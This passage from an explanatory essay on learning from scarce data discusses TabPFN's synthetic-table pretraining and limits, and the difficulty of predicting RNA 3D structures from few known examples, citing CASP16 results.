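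On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best earlier methods tuned for four hours. It also did about as well with half the rows as CatBoost, the strongest single competitor, did with all of them. This roughly twofold gain in data efficiency could let a hospital recruit half as many patients for a study, but it is small compared with the gap between people and language models.

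The network has to process the whole table for every prediction, so table size is its main limit. The first version, from 2022, handled about 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the version published in Nature handled 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN-2.5, which the company Prior Labs released in November 2025, raised this to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. A more fundamental problem is that training on synthetic tables gives the network general assumptions about how causes produce effects, but no medical knowledge. If forty patients are too few to show that smoking damages the lungs, TabPFN can't fall back on already knowing it, as a doctor can.

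Of the cases here, TabPFN comes closest to making up for a shortage of data with better learning. But its designers trained this efficient learner inefficiently, on more tables than any statistician could look at in a lifetime. They could do so because a program can generate the tables without any information about the hospital that will use the model. This is some evidence that slow learners can help to build fast ones, though people chose the kinds of causal relationships that the program samples.

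### RNA structures

Biologists have no comparable source of synthetic data for the shapes of RNA molecules. RNA is a chain built from four chemical letters. It carries genetic instructions and does many other jobs in cells, and what a molecule does depends partly on how it folds. Experiments to find the folded shape are slow, and many RNA molecules move too much to give a clear picture. *Accurate RNA 3D structure prediction using a language model-based deep learning method* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that structures containing only RNA made up less than 1% of the roughly 214,000 structures in the main public archive. By comparison, DeepMind had about 170,000 protein structures when it trained AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting how proteins fold.

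Shen and colleagues tried transfer by first training a language model on about 23.7 million RNA sequences, which are plentiful because reading an RNA's letters is far easier than finding its shape. This improved predictions, but not to the level reached for proteins. CASP, a regular contest in which groups predict structures before anyone publishes them, set 42 problems involving RNA and DNA in 2024. Kretsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* that no prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the archive already held a closely related structure.

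That dependence suggests that the shortage of structures is the main limit. RNA may also be harder to predict than protein, because its four letters give fewer clues than a protein's 20 building blocks. Neither more data nor transfer had solved the problem by then, so an algorithm that learned more from 2,000 structures would have been very valuable. The top three groups in the contest all relied on human experts to guide or correct their programs, which means people still got more from the few known structures than automatic methods did.
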